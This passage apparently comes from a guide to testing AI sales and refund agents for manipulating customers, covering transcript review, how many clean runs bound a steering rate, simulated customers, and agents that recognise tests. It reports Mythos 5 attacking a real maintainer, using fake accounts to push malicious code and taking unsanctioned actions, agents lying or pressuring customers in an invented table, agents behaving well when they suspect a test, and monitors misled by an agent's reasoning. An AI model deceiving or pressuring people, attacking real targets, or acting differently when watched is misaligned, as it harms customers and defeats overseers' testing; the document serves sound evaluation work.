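5. **Log why each assumption held.** A run-time contract can record that the customer typed yes. A reviewer with the transcript and the shop's records has to work out what led to it.

The last step can reveal steering that the comparison misses. In this invented example, each policy handles 200 conversations.

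| What led to the customer's yes | Reference policy | Agent under test |
|---|---|---|
| A truthful and complete offer | 120 | 104 |
| An offer that omitted the right to return | 0 | 9 |
| Repeated requests after a refusal | 0 | 7 |
| A false statement | 0 | 8 |
| All acceptances | 120 | 128 |

Acceptance rises from 60% to 64%, which is within a tolerance of five percentage points. But 24 of the agent's 128 acceptances followed pressure, a lie or a misleading omission. The total barely changed because the agent also made fewer complete offers and lost some customers who would have accepted one. Two reviewers should classify each transcript independently, without knowing which policy produced it, because distinguishing a reminder from a repeated request takes judgment.

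They should also log failed attempts to steer people. Both maintainers in the 2026 events refused, so a log that covered only the runs where the assumption held would have missed both cases. In the corridor, that means recording the horn and the sudden acceleration even when a nurse still steps out.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agent steers people on a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no steering in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can be 95% confident that p is below the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

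(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If none of AISI's 122 runs had shown deception, p, the 95% upper limit on the deception rate, would be 1 − 0.05^(1/122), or about 2.4%. For low rates, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. An agent that deceived one person in 50 would still pass a 122-run test about one time in 12.

| Clean runs | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 122 | 2.4% |
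| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| About 30,000 | 0.01% |

To show that an agent steers people in at most 0.1% of conversations, testers need about 3,000 runs with no steering. If the agent steers in one run, they need about 4,700 runs in total. At a shop with 100,000 refund conversations a year, an agent within that limit might still steer 100 customers.

Pooling different agents can make a test look more informative than it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. That is 21% (95% confidence interval about 11% to 35%), compared with 8% for all seven models together. The five models that took no such actions had 44 runs between them. If AISI divided these evenly, each model had about nine, which is too few to rule out a rate of 28%.

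Pooling different conditions has the same effect. In *Instrumental Choices*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in 168 runs each, which suggests a shortcut rate of at most 1.8%. But only 21 of each model's runs had the official route blocked, the condition where shortcuts were most common overall. Those 21 runs alone leave rates of up to 13% plausible in that condition.

Runs may also be less independent than they look. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so one agent's behaviour could affect the next. A shop has a milder version of the problem if it repeats a few scenarios many times. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by

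1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of repeats per scenario and r is the correlation between repeats. Suppose the shop runs 100 scenarios 30 times each, and r is 0.1. Its 3,000 runs are then worth only 769 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.39%. Writing more scenarios would help more than repeating the old ones.

Reviewers can also miss steering. If they notice only 80% of it in the transcripts, the shop needs about 3,750 apparently clean runs to establish the 0.1% limit.

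Testers with a small budget can learn more from a comparison. In *Instrumental Choices*, blocking the honest route raised the rate from roughly 2% to 18%. About 55 runs under each condition give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. The comparison shows whether the agent responds to the incentive, and designers can fix that before they pay for 3,000 runs. It doesn't establish how often the agent will steer real customers.

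### Simulated people

Few designers can run thousands of conversations with real people, so most will use a language model to play the customer. This works for measuring what the agent says. The scripted buyer in the sales conversation never reacts, but software can still compare the seller's answers with the product's records. A shop can count false deadlines the same way.

Simulated customers are much less reliable for measuring whether steering works. In *CogManip*, GPT-4o played the user. Each extra point for false urgency, the tactic behind the one-minute deadline, was associated with a drop of 0.037 in the simulated user's resistance, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each extra point for faking authority with a drop of 0.126. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may not reproduce the emotions, irrationality and resistance of real people. For example, a customer who has been up all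 night with a baby may give in to a deadline that GPT-4o would question.

The test may also overstate the danger if the agent exploits quirks of the language model playing the customer, as happened in *LOGIGEN*. Using several models as customers makes this less likely. The shop can check the simulated customers by comparing how often they and real customers accept a truthful offer. If simulated customers accept it 90% of the time and real ones 60%, the simulation leaves out much of the reluctance that the test depends on.

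The shop could measure the effect on real people by recruiting volunteers who agree beforehand that the agent may mislead them. They would spend test money, and the shop would tell them afterwards which of the agent's statements were false. The volunteers would probably be warier than ordinary customers, so the results might understate the effect.

The maintainer in AISI's test had not volunteered to take part. A tester who gives an agent a motive to steer people has to make sure it can reach only participants. AISI is now restricting its agents' internet access more closely and adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents that summer had different causes but all involved unmonitored agents.

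### Agents that recognise a test

An agent might behave well only because it has noticed that it is being tested. In *Instrumental Choices*, a search of the agents' visible text from 1,680 runs found 11 clear cases of an agent suspecting a test. The agent took the shortcut in only one of them. The search would have missed any suspicion that didn't appear in the visible text. Zaman and colleagues didn't measure whether agents recognized the test.

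Even a large test can lose most of its value this way. Suppose an agent recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. Only 300 of 3,000 clean runs are then evidence of how it behaves with customers, and the upper limit on its rate of steering rises from 0.1% to 1%. The testers wouldn't know the limit had risen, because they don't know how often the agent recognised the test.

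The opposite problem arose in the AISI incident, where the agent's reasoning often treated its real targets as part of a simulation. If the agent sincerely believed this, the incident would be weaker evidence about how it treats people. To investigate, both AISI and Anthropic reran the agent from chosen points with altered information about its targets.

Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one such point, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the rate fell to 13% when researchers edited Mythos 5's notes beforehand to warn that its actions could harm real people. Once an attack was under way, the agent stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when it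 saw explicit evidence that the developers were real.

AISI researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, edited to warn that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but the attack rate didn't fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The summary described work already in progress, which may explain why the warnings had less effect than in Anthropic's early replays. Test runs should therefore be long enough for an agent to commit to a plan, and the person should object both before and after that point.

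Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the agent's stated reasons were unreliable. It often gave invalid reasons for concluding that people were simulated, and it often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat unwanted behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the agent's reasoning mentions a simulation.

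Anthropic reached a similar view in September after studying other incidents in which its models attacked real systems during tests. The company first said that the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation, and now regrets relying on the models' own statements. It also found that some of its automated monitors would have missed the worst incident because they relied on the agent's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Reviewers of a refund agent should therefore classify its conversations using the shop's records and what the agent told the customer, and give little weight to the agent's explanations.

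In Anthropic's simulation of one of those incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two later models did in roughly 30%. But the later models took such an action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagreed after the October investigations about whether newer models had behaved better because of better training or because they recognised the test.

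Designers can look for this problem by running the same scenario at several levels of realism. One version might use an invented shop and obvious placeholder names, and another might copy a real conversation up to the point where the customer hesitates. If the agent lies more often in the realistic version, its clean record in the artificial one is little evidence of honesty. Matching rates are reassuring, but the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

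The shop can avoid the problem altogether by reviewing a random sample of real conversations after launch. It should start with few customers, let any of them get a full refund, and let reviewers reverse any acceptance that followed a false statement. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests didn't reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave, so even a shop that has tested its agent carefully has reason to keep checking.
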